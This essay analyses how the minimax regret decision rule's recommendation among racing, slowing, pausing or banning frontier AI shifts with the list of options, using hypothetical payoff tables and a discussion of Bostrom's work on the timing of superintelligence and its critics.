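# How minimax regret's advice on pausing, slowing or racing on AI depends on the list of options

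## How minimax regret works, and why it is applied to AI

Minimax regret is a rule for choosing between options when there are no reliable probabilities. It measures how far each option falls short of the best available option in each possible state of the world, and selects the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Economists apply it to climate policy, and a little published work now applies it to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Even when the rule, the values and the possible states of the world stay the same, it can recommend racing, slowing or pausing on AI, depending on which options are on the list.

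In the debate of late 2026, racing means developing frontier AI as fast as possible. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, says that competitive pressure makes any company or country reluctant to slow down alone. Slowing, as Amodei (2026) uses the word in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, means limiting how fast capabilities improve so that risk prevention can keep up. Pausing goes further by stopping training runs. Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reports that Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wants to stop the largest runs indefinitely, with exceptions for narrow models such as DeepMind's AlphaFold.

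### Choosing without probabilities

The usual way to decide under uncertainty is to maximise expected value, which means multiplying the payoff of each possible outcome by its probability, adding up the results for each option, and choosing the option with the largest total. This works only if the probabilities are meaningful. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the chances, from uncertainty, where they cannot. The legal scholar Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, uses the term "Knightian uncertainty" for situations in which people can say what might happen but not how likely it is.

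Sunstein counts AI as a possible example of a problem where nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes. He considers 10, 20, 40 and 60 percent as the probability that AI will do horrific harm within fifty years, and doubts that anyone has grounds for picking one. There is no record of past cases from which to calculate a frequency, and when many parts of a system interact in ways nobody can foresee, a probability estimate may have no basis.

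Some economists deny that such situations exist. Milton Friedman held that we may treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event, and an observer can often infer such probabilities from people's choices. Sunstein replies that an observer could do the same with his two Labradors, who also make decisions about cars and strangers, and that the dogs may still face real uncertainty. This seems right, since inferring a probability from someone's choices does not show that the person should act on it. But Sunstein also concedes that pure uncertainty is rare, and that regulators can often defend a range of probabilities even when they cannot defend a single number within it. This concession is important because a range is sometimes enough to tell which option has the highest expected value.

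Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, argues that generative AI is a complex and changing technology released into complex and changing human systems, so nobody can know some of its harmful outcomes in advance. If so, this is a problem for minimax regret as well as expected value, because minimax regret needs a list of the ways the world might be, even though it doesn't need their probabilities. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, make the general point that decision theory studies "known unknowns" rather than unknown ones. Minimax regret therefore suits people who can list what could happen with AI but can't say how likely each possibility is.

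### The rule and where it came from

Some vocabulary is needed. An option is a course of action that the decision maker could choose, and the menu, M, is the set of options from which the choice comes. A state is a way the world might be that the decision maker neither controls nor knows. The payoff u(a, s) is a number for how good things turn out if the decision maker takes option a and the state is s. The regret of a in s is then

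R(a, s) = [max over b in M of u(b, s)] − u(a, s)

An option's regret in a given state is the payoff of the best option in that state minus the option's own payoff. Its maximum regret is its largest regret across all states. Minimax regret selects the option whose maximum regret is smallest.

Leonard Savage, an American statistician, proposed minimax regret in 1951 in a review of a book by Abraham Wald. Wald had worked with maximin, the rule that chooses the option whose worst payoff is highest. Savage thought maximin far too pessimistic, and *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011) quotes his verdict that "no serious justification for it has ever been suggested". He proposed comparing each act's payoff with the best payoff achievable in the same state of the world.

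Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, prefers "loss" to "regret", a term others introduced, and complains that "regret" is "charged with emotion". The complaint is fair, since nobody has to feel anything and the decision maker may never learn how large the shortfall was.

### Racing against a permanent ban

Suppose a government has two options, racing or a permanent ban on building more advanced AI. There are also two possible states of the world, one where frontier development at full speed is safe and one where it is dangerous. The payoffs below are hypothetical and use a scale from 0 to 100.

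| Option | Payoff if safe at full speed | Payoff if dangerous at full speed | Regret if safe | Regret if dangerous | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 100 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Permanent ban | 40 | 40 | 60 | 0 | 60 |

If full speed is safe, racing is the best choice and the ban's payoff is 60 lower. If full speed is dangerous, the ban is best and racing's payoff is 40 lower. The maximum regret is therefore 40 for racing and 60 for the ban, so minimax regret recommends racing. Maximin, which also uses no probabilities, compares only the worst payoffs, 0 for racing and 40 for the ban, and so recommends the ban.

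If p is the probability that full speed is dangerous, racing has an expected value of 100 × (1 − p), while the ban is worth 40 whatever happens. The two are equal at p = 0.6, or 60 percent. Below that, racing has the higher expected value, and above it, the ban does. Sunstein's concession about ranges matters here. Someone who could defend a range of, say, 2 to 30 percent would not need minimax regret, because racing has the higher expected value throughout that range. Only someone whose range includes values on both sides of 60 percent needs a rule other than expected value.

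With two options and two states, minimax regret always picks the same option as expected value at even odds, which here gives 50 for racing and 40 for the ban. Sunstein considers it essentially arbitrary to treat unknown chances as equal, and a critic could fairly say that minimax regret amounts to doing that in this table. With more options or more states, the two methods can disagree.

The state "dangerous at full speed" describes what would happen if developers raced, whether or not they do. The table is therefore compatible with Amodei's (2026) argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI development is not a throw of dice with some fixed chance of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on how people build the systems. A government or a company could choose more careful ways of building, so these belong among the options.

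The payoffs are harder to defend than the states. If the ban's payoff is x instead of 40, with x no more than 100, the maximum regret is x for racing and 100 − x for the ban, so the advice switches from racing to the ban once x passes 50. Constantin reports that Max Hodak, a co-founder of Neuralink who sat on the same panel as Hendrycks, thinks that enforcing a halt would take a surveillance state. People who agree will set x below 40. Others think human extinction is so terrible that the difference between a world with advanced AI and a world without it looks small by comparison. If racing into danger means extinction, they will set x at 80 or 90, and minimax regret will recommend the ban. The rule doesn't require its user to estimate probabilities, but the user must still judge how much worse one outcome is than another.

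Savage also let the decision maker randomise. A government that raced with probability 0.6 and banned with probability 0.4 would reduce its maximum regret to 24. But a legislature seems unlikely to choose its AI policy by lot, so only the options without randomisation matter here.

### Why not just avoid the worst case?

Many people's first instinct about a possible catastrophe is closer to maximin, and that instinct has serious defenders. Sunstein discusses an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner in which option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody knows anything about the chances, B seems the sensible choice, and maximin selects it.

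Gardiner's defence builds on John Rawls, who thought maximin reasonable only when the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares very little about getting more than the minimum that maximin secures, and could hardly accept some of the outcomes that the other options might bring. Gardiner argues that precaution is right when these conditions hold and the threat is realistic, and offers climate change as an example.

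People who worry about extinction will readily grant that AI could have unacceptable outcomes, and it is at least arguable that reliable probabilities are absent. The condition of caring little for the gains is harder to meet. Amodei, who is asking for a slowdown, believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes of a father who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Somebody who holds that view cannot also say that the benefits hardly count. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) sets out the errors a government could make in deciding on a treaty to halt progress toward superintelligence. A government that wrongly refuses to sign risks human extinction, while one that wrongly halts risks losing economic, scientific and medical benefits and falling behind countries that carry on.

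This is also Sunstein's main argument against maximin. Eliminating the worst case can be very costly, can forgo large benefits or even "miracles", and can create uncertain risks of its own. A society that spent heavily to remove every hazard that could conceivably end in catastrophe might have nothing left for hazards that are terrible but not catastrophic, and quite likely to happen. Sunstein also gives a numerical example in which one option yields 10 at best and −5 at worst, and another yields 15 at best and −6 at worst. Maximin requires choosing the first, however little the difference between −5 and −6 matters.

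Sunstein still sees a place for maximin. He argues that the standard objection, that the rule presupposes infinite risk aversion, fails because it assumes the very probabilities that are missing. He thinks the rule makes most sense when one option's worst case is far worse than the other's and following the rule gives up little. He considers strong protective measures reasonable when waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he names AI as a possible case.

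Minimax regret puts both errors on one scale. The table includes both the 60 points that a needless ban would lose and the 40 that a disastrous race would lose, whereas maximin does not count the 60. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of climate-economy models, calls the regret rule less conservative than maximin for much the same reason, and reports that it has been used in climate policy and in planning agricultural research. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) warns that people sometimes confuse the two rules, although they yield the same choice only in special cases. They do so, for example, when the best available payoff is the same in every state, because regret is then a constant minus the payoff. Here the best payoffs differ between states (100 and 40), so the rules can disagree.

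Savage had another reason for preferring regret, and it bears on safety testing. Suppose someone is about to use a ladder that may be defective. Replacing it has a payoff of −1 whether or not it is defective. Using it has a payoff of 1 if the ladder is sound and −10 if it is defective, because of injuries. Maximin and minimax regret both recommend replacing the ladder, which has a maximum regret of 2, compared with 9 for using it. Now suppose there is also a free test that gives the wrong answer one time in ten (the error rate is illustrative and not Savage's). Using the ladder if it passes and replacing it if it fails has an average payoff of −1.9 if the ladder is defective and 0.8 if it is sound. The maximum regret of that plan is 0.9, so minimax regret recommends acting on the test. Maximin still recommends replacing the ladder regardless of the test, because −1.9 is worse than −1, and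 it would do so for any test that is less than perfect.

Savage found this absurd, and it would be just as strange in AI policy. With the payoffs in the table, a government that followed maximin would keep the ban whatever the result of a safety evaluation, as long as a dangerous system had any chance of passing it.

Savage also defended minimax regret as a rule for groups. People who must act together often disagree about how likely each outcome is, and it isn't obvious whose beliefs should prevail. In a phrase that Giocoli quotes, the rule keeps "the greatest violence done to anyone's opinion" as small as possible. This argument has some appeal for AI, because the people who must agree on a policy disagree enormously about the danger.

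Savage thought a categorical defence of minimax regret was "definitely out of the question", and Giocoli recounts that by 1961 he was calling the minimax theory of statistics an acknowledged failure. As a rough guide, *The Foundations of Statistics* suggests that the rule is most acceptable when the maximum regret it guarantees is quite small compared with what other serious options put at stake. Racing does poorly by that standard because its maximum regret is 40 on a scale of 100, against 60 for the only alternative, and the 40 is the regret from a catastrophe.

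## How a rejected option can reverse the advice

Suppose a government is choosing between racing and slowing. Someone then proposes a conditional pause, under which developers stop frontier work until they meet stated safety conditions. Even if the government rejects the pause, having it on the list of options can change minimax regret's advice from racing to slowing.

The example uses three states. In state B (benign), full speed is safe and rivals keep their agreements. In state H (hazardous), full speed is dangerous, but time would fix the problem. In state R (rivals), full speed is safe and rivals break their agreements. The payoffs are again hypothetical and on a scale from 0 to 100.

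| Option | Payoff in B | Payoff in H | Payoff in R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Slow | 55 | 40 | 40 |
| Conditional pause | 50 | 90 | 0 |

These numbers fit a plausible story. In H, racing is a catastrophe, while the pause does very well because developers use the time to remove the danger and then get most of the benefits. Slowing gives them only some of that time. In R, the pause is the worst option because the government has stopped and its rivals haven't.

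### Racing wins, then slowing wins

If racing and slowing are the only options, the best available payoffs are 100 in B, 40 in H and 60 in R. Racing gives the best payoff in B and R but falls 40 short in H. Slowing gives the best payoff in H but falls 45 short in B and 20 short in R. The maximum regret is therefore 40 for racing and 45 for slowing, so racing is narrowly the better choice under minimax regret.

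Adding the pause raises the best available payoff in H from 40 to 90.

| Option | Regret in B | Regret in H | Regret in R | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Slow | 45 | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| Conditional pause | 50 | 0 | 60 | 60 |

Now minimax regret recommends slowing. The government has learned nothing new about AI, and racing and slowing have exactly the payoffs they had before.

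The pause wins in both of the other pairs, which makes the result stranger. If the government can only slow or pause, the maximum regret is 50 for slowing and 40 for pausing. If it can only race or pause, the maximum regret is 90 for racing and 60 for pausing.

| Menu | Race | Slow | Conditional pause | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, Slow | 40 | 45 | not offered | Race |
| Slow, Conditional pause | not offered | 50 | 40 | Conditional pause |
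| Race, Conditional pause | 90 | not offered | 60 | Conditional pause |
| All three | 90 | 50 | 60 | Slow |

Slowing loses both of its pairwise contests but wins when the government compares all three options. It isn't the best of the three in any state. It wins because its payoff is never more than 50 below the best, while racing falls 90 short in H and the pause falls 60 short in R. The pairwise contests with slowing understate these shortfalls because slowing itself has a lower payoff than the best option in both states. Racing's payoff of 0 in H is 90 below the pause's but only 40 below slowing's, and the pause's payoff of 0 in R is 60 below racing's but only 40 below slowing's.

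### Why the order changes

Minimax regret measures every option against the best payoff in each state, so a new option can change the regrets of the old ones only by beating all of them in at least one state. In each such state, the regret of every old option rises by the margin between the new best payoff and the old one. Their regrets in the other states stay the same.

The pause beats the other two options only in H, where it beats the better of them by 50. Adding it therefore raises regret in H by 50 for both, from 40 to 90 for racing and from 0 to 50 for slowing. Racing already had its worst regret in H, so its maximum regret also rises by 50. Slowing's worst regret was 45, in B, so its new regret of 50 in H raises its maximum by only 5. In general, a new option most increases the maximum regret of options whose worst regret was already where the new option is best.

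Savage described the same mechanism by comparing a "narrow" problem with a "wide" one that contains one more act. He also pointed out that the effect typically occurs across whole ranges of payoffs, not just for an unusual combination of numbers.

To find the range in this example, let h be the pause's payoff in H and keep all the other payoffs fixed. If h is 40 or less, slowing is at least as good as the pause in every state, so adding the pause changes nothing. Above 40, racing's maximum regret equals h. Slowing's maximum regret stays at 45 until h reaches 85, and after that it is h − 40. The pause's maximum regret, which occurs in R, is 60 throughout.

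| Pause's payoff in H | Race | Slow | Conditional pause | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 45 | 60 | Race |
| 44 | 44 | 45 | 60 | Race |
| 45 | 45 | 45 | 60 | Race and Slow tie |
| 46 | 46 | 45 | 60 | Slow |
| 90 | 90 | 50 | 60 | Slow |
| 100 | 100 | 60 | 60 | Slow and the pause tie |

The advice changes from racing to slowing when the pause's value in H rises above 45. At 46, the pause is 6 points better than slowing in H, but 5 points worse in B and 40 points worse in R, so few people would recommend it. Yet a government following the rule would race if it valued the pause at 44 in H and slow if it valued it at 46. Probably no one could estimate the value of a pause in a hazardous world that precisely.

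Something similar has come up in practice. Britain's National Energy System Operator uses minimax regret, under the name "least worst regret", to decide which reinforcements to the electricity grid are worth building. In *CSNP*, a report for the operator, Palmer, Lincoln and colleagues (2025) applied the rule to 32 combinations of reinforcements in four scenarios. When they added £10 million, or 0.04 percent, to the cost of the winning combination in one scenario, the rule selected a different combination.

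The parallel is imperfect because Palmer and colleagues changed the cost of the winner itself, whereas in the AI example the advice is sensitive to a number for an option that the government isn't going to choose. Any rule can change its recommendation when two options are nearly level. The probabilistic method that Palmer and colleagues prefer also switched, though it at least showed how close the options were, with the new winner ahead in only 57 percent of the probability assignments they tried.

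A new option can't change minimax regret's choice among the others if one of them dominates it. Decision theorists also agree that nobody should choose a dominated option, as *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* notes. *Maximin Safety* (Gulko and Leung, 2015) contrasts this with how people behave, describing an experiment in which 36 percent of 106 people offered $6 or a Cross pen took the pen. Among 115 other people who were also offered a second, inferior pen, 46 percent took the Cross pen and 2 percent took the inferior one. Psychologists call this the decoy effect. Minimax regret cannot produce it, because the inferior pen is never the best choice and so leaves every regret unchanged.

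*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) states a slightly stronger principle. If new options are never strictly the best in any state, adding them doesn't change the choice among the old options unless the decision maker picks one of the new ones. This holds even if no single old option dominates the new ones. Nobody can therefore change the advice on AI by adding plainly bad options to the list. But this protection is limited, because people usually propose a policy with some situation in mind where it would do better than the alternatives, as they obviously do with a pause.

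### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Minimax regret here violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the requirement that adding or removing an unchosen option should not change the choice among the others. *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) gives a version that is easy to check: someone who chooses an option from a menu must also choose it from every smaller menu that contains it. Minimax regret selects slowing from the full menu but from neither of the two smaller menus that include it.

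Kalai and colleagues note that choices can follow a single ranking only if they meet this requirement. So no single ranking of racing, slowing and the pause would yield all the recommendations above.

They also discuss a well-known example from Luce and Raiffa. A customer picks chicken when a restaurant offers chicken and steak, but picks steak when it offers frog's legs as well. The economist Amartya Sen had a sensible explanation, which is that the customer learns something about the quality of the other dishes from seeing frog's legs on the menu. That explanation doesn't apply here, because the table fixes the payoffs of racing and slowing. A real government might learn something about its rivals from learning that a pause is possible, but it should then revise the payoffs, and any change in the advice would come from that revision.

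A choice reversal occurs when adding an option that the decision maker rejects moves the choice from one old option to another. The switch from racing to slowing is a choice reversal. Another occurs when racing joins a menu of slowing and the pause, because the government rejects racing but switches from the pause to slowing.

A ranking reversal occurs when a new option changes the order of two old ones, whether or not the decision maker chooses the new one. Racing originally ranked ahead of slowing, with a maximum regret of 40 against 45. Adding the pause puts racing behind, at 90 against 50. A choice reversal always involves a ranking reversal, but a ranking reversal doesn't always change the choice. Suppose the pause were worth 60 in B and 20 in R, and still 90 in H. Its maximum regret would be 40, and the government would choose it. Racing and slowing would still have switched order,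 with maximum regrets of 90 and 50, but this wouldn't affect the choice as long as the pause remained available.

Savage credits the objection to the statistician Herman Chernoff and illustrates it with a customer who switches from chicken to duck after noticing that the butcher also sells geese. Savage thought such a switch looked more natural in a group. For example, a banquet committee about to agree on chicken might hear that goose is also available and compromise on duck.

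The AI numbers fit the banquet committee example quite well if we suppose there are three factions, each certain that a different one of the three states is true. If the only options are racing and slowing, the faction that believes in H assigns racing a regret of 40, and the faction that believes in B assigns slowing a regret of 45. Once a pause is possible, the H faction compares racing with pausing, and the regret it assigns to racing rises to 90. No faction assigns slowing a regret above 50, so slowing becomes the compromise. People dispute whether this makes the reversal acceptable, but it shows that the reversal needn't come from confusion.

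### Maximin and expected value stay put

Unlike minimax regret, its two main alternatives, maximin and expected value, each give the same advice with or without the pause. The worst payoffs are 0 for racing, 40 for slowing and 0 for the pause, so maximin recommends slowing. If the three states are equally likely, the expected values are about 53.3 for racing, 45 for slowing and 46.7 for the pause, so expected value recommends racing.

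Both rules score an option by its own payoffs alone, so the order of two options can't depend on a third. Zachary (2016) draws the same contrast in a study of electricity planning, *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*, and calls the dependence on other options a "dubious property" of the regret rule. A stable rule can still give bad advice. Maximin's recommendation doesn't change here, but maximin would also ignore an excellent safety test.

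The advice reverses because minimax regret scores each option only by its largest regret, not because it measures options against one another. Expected value can also be calculated from regrets, since the option with the highest expected payoff always has the lowest expected regret. At equal odds, adding the pause raises the expected regret of both racing and slowing by 50/3, or about 16.7, so racing stays ahead by the same 8.3 points as before. Under minimax regret, the same increase of 50 in both options' regret adds 50 to one option's score and 5 to the other's.

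Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, consider any rule that combines an option's regrets into a single score, where the score varies continuously and never improves when a regret gets larger. They prove that if there are at least three options and the rule satisfies the independence of irrelevant alternatives, it is equivalent to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities. Anyone who wants to score options by their regrets without any dependence on the list of options must therefore act as if the states had probabilities, which minimax regret was supposed to avoid.

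Using a range of probabilities doesn't remove the problem. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) describes a player, Ida, who puts the probability of a certain move between 25 and 100 percent and minimises her regret over that range. When she has four actions available, three tie for best. Removing one of the three breaks the tie between the other two.

Adding the pause also makes minimax regret disagree with expected value at even odds. With only racing and slowing available, both methods recommend racing. With all three options, minimax regret recommends slowing, which has the lowest expected value at even odds. Slowing has the highest expected value only if the probability of B is below about 14 percent, and then only for some ways of dividing the rest between H and R. For example, if B is impossible, H has a probability of 40 percent and R has 60 percent, the expected value is 40 for slowing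 and 36 for each of the other two. A government that thinks the benign state is fairly likely, even without a precise number, therefore has some reason to distrust the recommendation to slow.

### The power of whoever draws up the menu

An official who chooses which options to list can make any of the three the minimax regret choice. Listing only racing and slowing leads to racing. Listing pausing with just one of the other two leads to pausing, and listing all three leads to slowing. The official can do this without misstating any payoffs, and each list would look reasonable in a briefing paper.

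The advice can also depend on how the government compares the options. If it compares them two at a time and drops the loser of each round, it chooses the pause, whatever the order, because the pause beats both of the others. If it compares all three at once, it chooses to slow. With other payoffs, there may be no option that beats both of the others. Anderson and Zachary construct a case in which each of three options beats one of the others and loses to the remaining one, so the result of pairwise comparisons would depend on which pair came first.

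An official who can add invented options has even more power. Anderson and Zachary argue that any option that is strictly the best in some state can become the minimax-regret choice if someone adds an option with suitable payoffs. The added option should be outstanding in the state where the favoured option leads and terrible in every other state. Its high payoff in that one state raises the old options' regret there until that regret determines the choice between them, and the favoured option has the least. Its terrible payoffs elsewhere ensure that it isn't chosen itself. If the menu is racing and slowing, an advocate of slowing could add an option worth 0 in B, 0 in R and anything above 45 in H.

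This argument sets no limit on the added option's payoff. If payoffs can't exceed 100, added options can turn the advice away from racing but not back to it. Once the pause is on the list, racing's maximum regret is 90, and adding more options can't lower it. Slowing's maximum regret can't exceed 60, because its lowest payoff is 40. Anyone who wants the rule to recommend racing must therefore keep the pause off the list, for instance by arguing that it is unworkable. So a dispute about whether a pause is workable can settle the choice between racing and slowing, even if everyone agrees that the pause itself would be rejected.

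Planners of public infrastructure face the same problem when firms compete to have their projects built. In another of Anderson and Zachary's examples, a planner can build any combination of projects X, Y and Z, and their costs add up. With all three on the list, minimax regret selects Y alone. Without Z, it selects X and Y. The firm behind X therefore has a strong interest in keeping Z off the list, even though Z isn't built in either case. As before, the extra option raises the best result in one scenario. Building Y and Z together is the cheapest plan there, which greatly increases the regret of building X and Y.

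In *CSNP*, a companion note to the report by Palmer and colleagues, Dent, Wilson and Zachary (2025) warn Britain's energy operator that interested parties could game the rule in this way, even with an option that is not sensible in itself. They cite no case of this happening, but both documents recommend replacing the rule.

In AI policy, too, some of the people proposing options have a stake in the result. Amodei, who is asking for a slowdown, runs Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to slow. But the list of options can decide the result even when everyone acts in good faith. An adviser who believes that rivals would never honour a pause may leave it off the list to save time, and the government will then race instead of slowing.

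## Whether slowing down means "never" or "later"

In the first table, racing has a lower maximum regret (40) than a permanent ban (60). But most people who want to slow AI down want developers to wait until it is safe to continue, which is a different option from a permanent ban and has different payoffs.

Suppose the government adds a conditional pause, called "later" for short. This option has a payoff of 80 if full speed is safe, because the benefits arrive late, and 70 if full speed is dangerous, because developers use the time to remove most of the danger. These payoffs, again hypothetical, differ from the pause's payoffs in the three-state example because there is no state here in which rivals break their agreements.

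| Option | Payoff if safe at full speed | Payoff if dangerous at full speed | Regret if safe | Regret if dangerous | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 100 | 0 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Permanent ban | 40 | 40 | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Later | 80 | 70 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Minimax regret now recommends "later" by a wide margin.

### What any rule would do, and what only this one does

"Later" is better than the ban in both states, so any sensible rule, not just minimax regret, drops the ban once "later" is on the list. Maximin also chooses "later", because its worst payoff, 70, is the highest of any option.

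Expected value gives "later" slightly weaker support. If p is the probability that full speed is dangerous, "later" is worth 80 − 10p and racing is worth 100 × (1 − p), so "later" has the higher expected value once p passes 2/9, or about 22 percent. The ban ("never") beat racing only when p was above 60 percent. Someone who could defend a range of 2 to 30 percent for p therefore didn't need minimax regret to choose between racing and the ban, because expected value favored racing across the whole range. With "later" available, the same range includes values on both sides of the threshold, so expected value no longer gives a single answer.

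Any of these rules can choose a good option when it joins the list, but minimax regret also reverses the order of the other two. The ban now ranks ahead of racing, with a maximum regret of 60 against 70. This is a ranking reversal but not a choice reversal, because the government chooses the new option. Expected value and maximin leave the order of the ban and racing unchanged, as they did in the three-state example.

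As before, the ranking of the two old options reverses because "later" adds 30 to the regret of both in the dangerous state, where only racing had its largest regret. With these payoffs, this happens whenever the payoff of "later" is above 60 in the dangerous state, whatever its payoff in the safe state.

If the pause becomes unavailable, minimax regret favors racing, even though the ban ranks second in the last column. Taking "later" off the list returns the regrets to 40 and 60, which puts racing ahead again. This assumes the government stops measuring regret against the option it has lost. Whether it should do so is a separate question.

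Adding a pause to the list could also move the choice from racing to the ban, even if the pause itself is rejected. Its payoff would have to be below 40 if full speed is safe and above 60 if full speed is dangerous. It is hard to think of a pause that is worse than never building safe AI but does so well against dangerous AI, so this case probably matters less than the reordering.

### From "now or never" to "when"

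Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives the clearest published example of replacing "never" with "later" in the list of options. He asks when it would be best to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, counting only the interests of people alive now. His first models maximise expected years of life, and later ones adjust those years for quality, for how soon they come and for risk aversion. He does not use minimax regret.

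He starts with a choice between launching immediately and never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everybody's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching gives the longer life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

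This holds for any x below about 97 percent. That threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33 percent. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because refusing to play doesn't lead to death.

But a patient can also put off the operation until the surgeons improve. Bostrom's next model adds this possibility. People go on dying at the present rate until the launch, while safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year. If P(t) is the risk that remains after t years, the expected years of life from launching at time t are

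40 × (1 − e^(−t/40)) + e^(−t/40) × (1 − P(t)) × 1,400

The first term is the life people can expect before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times 1,400. Some of the delays that maximise this sum are as follows.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
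| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

When research removes 10 percent of the risk each year, the formula favours waiting until the risk is down to about 19 percent and then launching. This takes months if the risk starts at 20 percent and most of a decade if it starts at 50 percent. The wait is shorter when progress is very fast, because the work is soon done, and also when progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little.

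"Never" is one of the options in these models, and it is sometimes the best one. In the basic model, it is best if the initial risk is 99 percent and safety research makes no progress. If people also discount future years at 3 percent a year, it is best at an initial risk of 50 percent, also without progress. In most other cases the best delay is zero, a few months or a single-digit number of years. So someone who accepts Bostrom's assumptions and thinks the risk is 50 percent would launch immediately if the only alternative were "never", but would wait nine years if research could remove a tenth of the risk each year.

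We can apply minimax regret to his numbers, though he doesn't do so himself. Suppose there are two possible states, one in which an immediate launch would succeed and one in which it would kill everyone, and that a pause would remove the danger completely. A five-year pause then gives a life expectancy of about 1,240 years in both states, and a one-year pause gives about 1,366. These are the maximum regrets, in years of life:

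| Menu | Launch now | Never | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now or never | 40 | 1,360 | not offered |
| With a five-year pause | 1,240 | 1,360 | 160 |
| With a one-year pause | 1,366 | 1,360 | 34 |

As expected, the pause ranks first whenever it is available. Launching now ranks ahead of never launching if the pause takes five years, but narrowly behind if it takes one. It is hard to see why quicker work by safety researchers should make never launching look better compared with launching now.

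### Whose lives count

Critics objected more to the inputs to Bostrom's calculation than to his arithmetic. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström says the paper leaves out future generations, though Bostrom's earlier work did much to bring them into the discussion. He adds that it considers how long and how well living people would live, but mostly ignores what they prefer. He suggests that an average person wouldn't accept even a 1 percent risk of extinction in 2030 in exchange for a thousand years of life. He also thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone launches, and says the paper never mentions consent.

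Bostrom answered similar objections in the LessWrong comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The researcher Jan Kulveit argued that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that the surgery comparison leaves out the patient's own wishes. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse counting only existing people as the whole of ethics, and regards it as one component of a more plausible view. He also said that, whoever ought to decide about AI, a patient can make the final decision and still want an analysis of the odds. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't meet Häggström's demand for consent, which applies to acting rather than analysing.

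Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected more harshly that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a faint hope of immortality. He also said that governments do care about later generations, as their policies on climate and nuclear waste show. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on people alive today, and may even harm later generations on balance by leaving them so much debt. But Habryka had claimed only that hardly anyone is indifferent to extinction as long as everyone now alive dies content, and that seems right. His claim doesn't require governments to weigh present and future people equally.

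The length of the delay depends heavily on whose lives count. Another commenter rebuilt Bostrom's basic model and supposed that people would give up 10 percent of their own life expectancy to make the launch safer for later generations. With an initial risk of 20 percent and yearly progress of 10 percent, the delay grows from 8 months to 11 years. The life expectancy of people now alive falls from about 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch falls from about 19 percent to about 6 percent. None of the cases in Bostrom's basic table would then call for an immediate launch. This supports a longer delay, but not a permanent one, as long as safety research keeps making progress.

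Kulveit expected people to quote the paper as a case for speed and then retreat to its narrow technical claims when challenged. Bostrom replied that this was plausible, and that staying "on message" was not his strength. Häggström complained that Bostrom himself can always answer critics by saying that he was only working out one moral view. The 97 percent figure is probably the one people are most likely to quote without its assumptions. When a reader objected that no decent person would accept such odds, Bostrom said that the simple model is meant to show only that life expectancy would rise, not that the odds are acceptable.

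Some of the critics wanted more options on the list. One suggested that, if the aim is to save people now alive, they could be frozen until medicine can revive them. Others pointed to research on ageing that doesn't need superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that progress on either would justify a longer wait, but noted that hardly anyone signs up for freezing and that research on ageing has been slow. The paper does include a case in which death rates fall sharply before the launch, and the best delays get longer. It doesn't estimate how likely that is. This omission matters because a good way of keeping people alive in the meantime would remove most of the harm of waiting.

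### How people word their proposals

In public debate, people often use "ban" for proposals to wait until certain conditions are met. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. The statement has more than 71,000 signatures. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed it, included the time limit in the title of his response, *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

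On this wording, the proposal belongs in the row for "later". But the signatories only rule out lifting the prohibition before there is consensus and public support, and do not promise that it will be lifted once there is both. The proposal is also narrower than a pause on all frontier development, because it covers only superintelligence, not every system more capable than today's.

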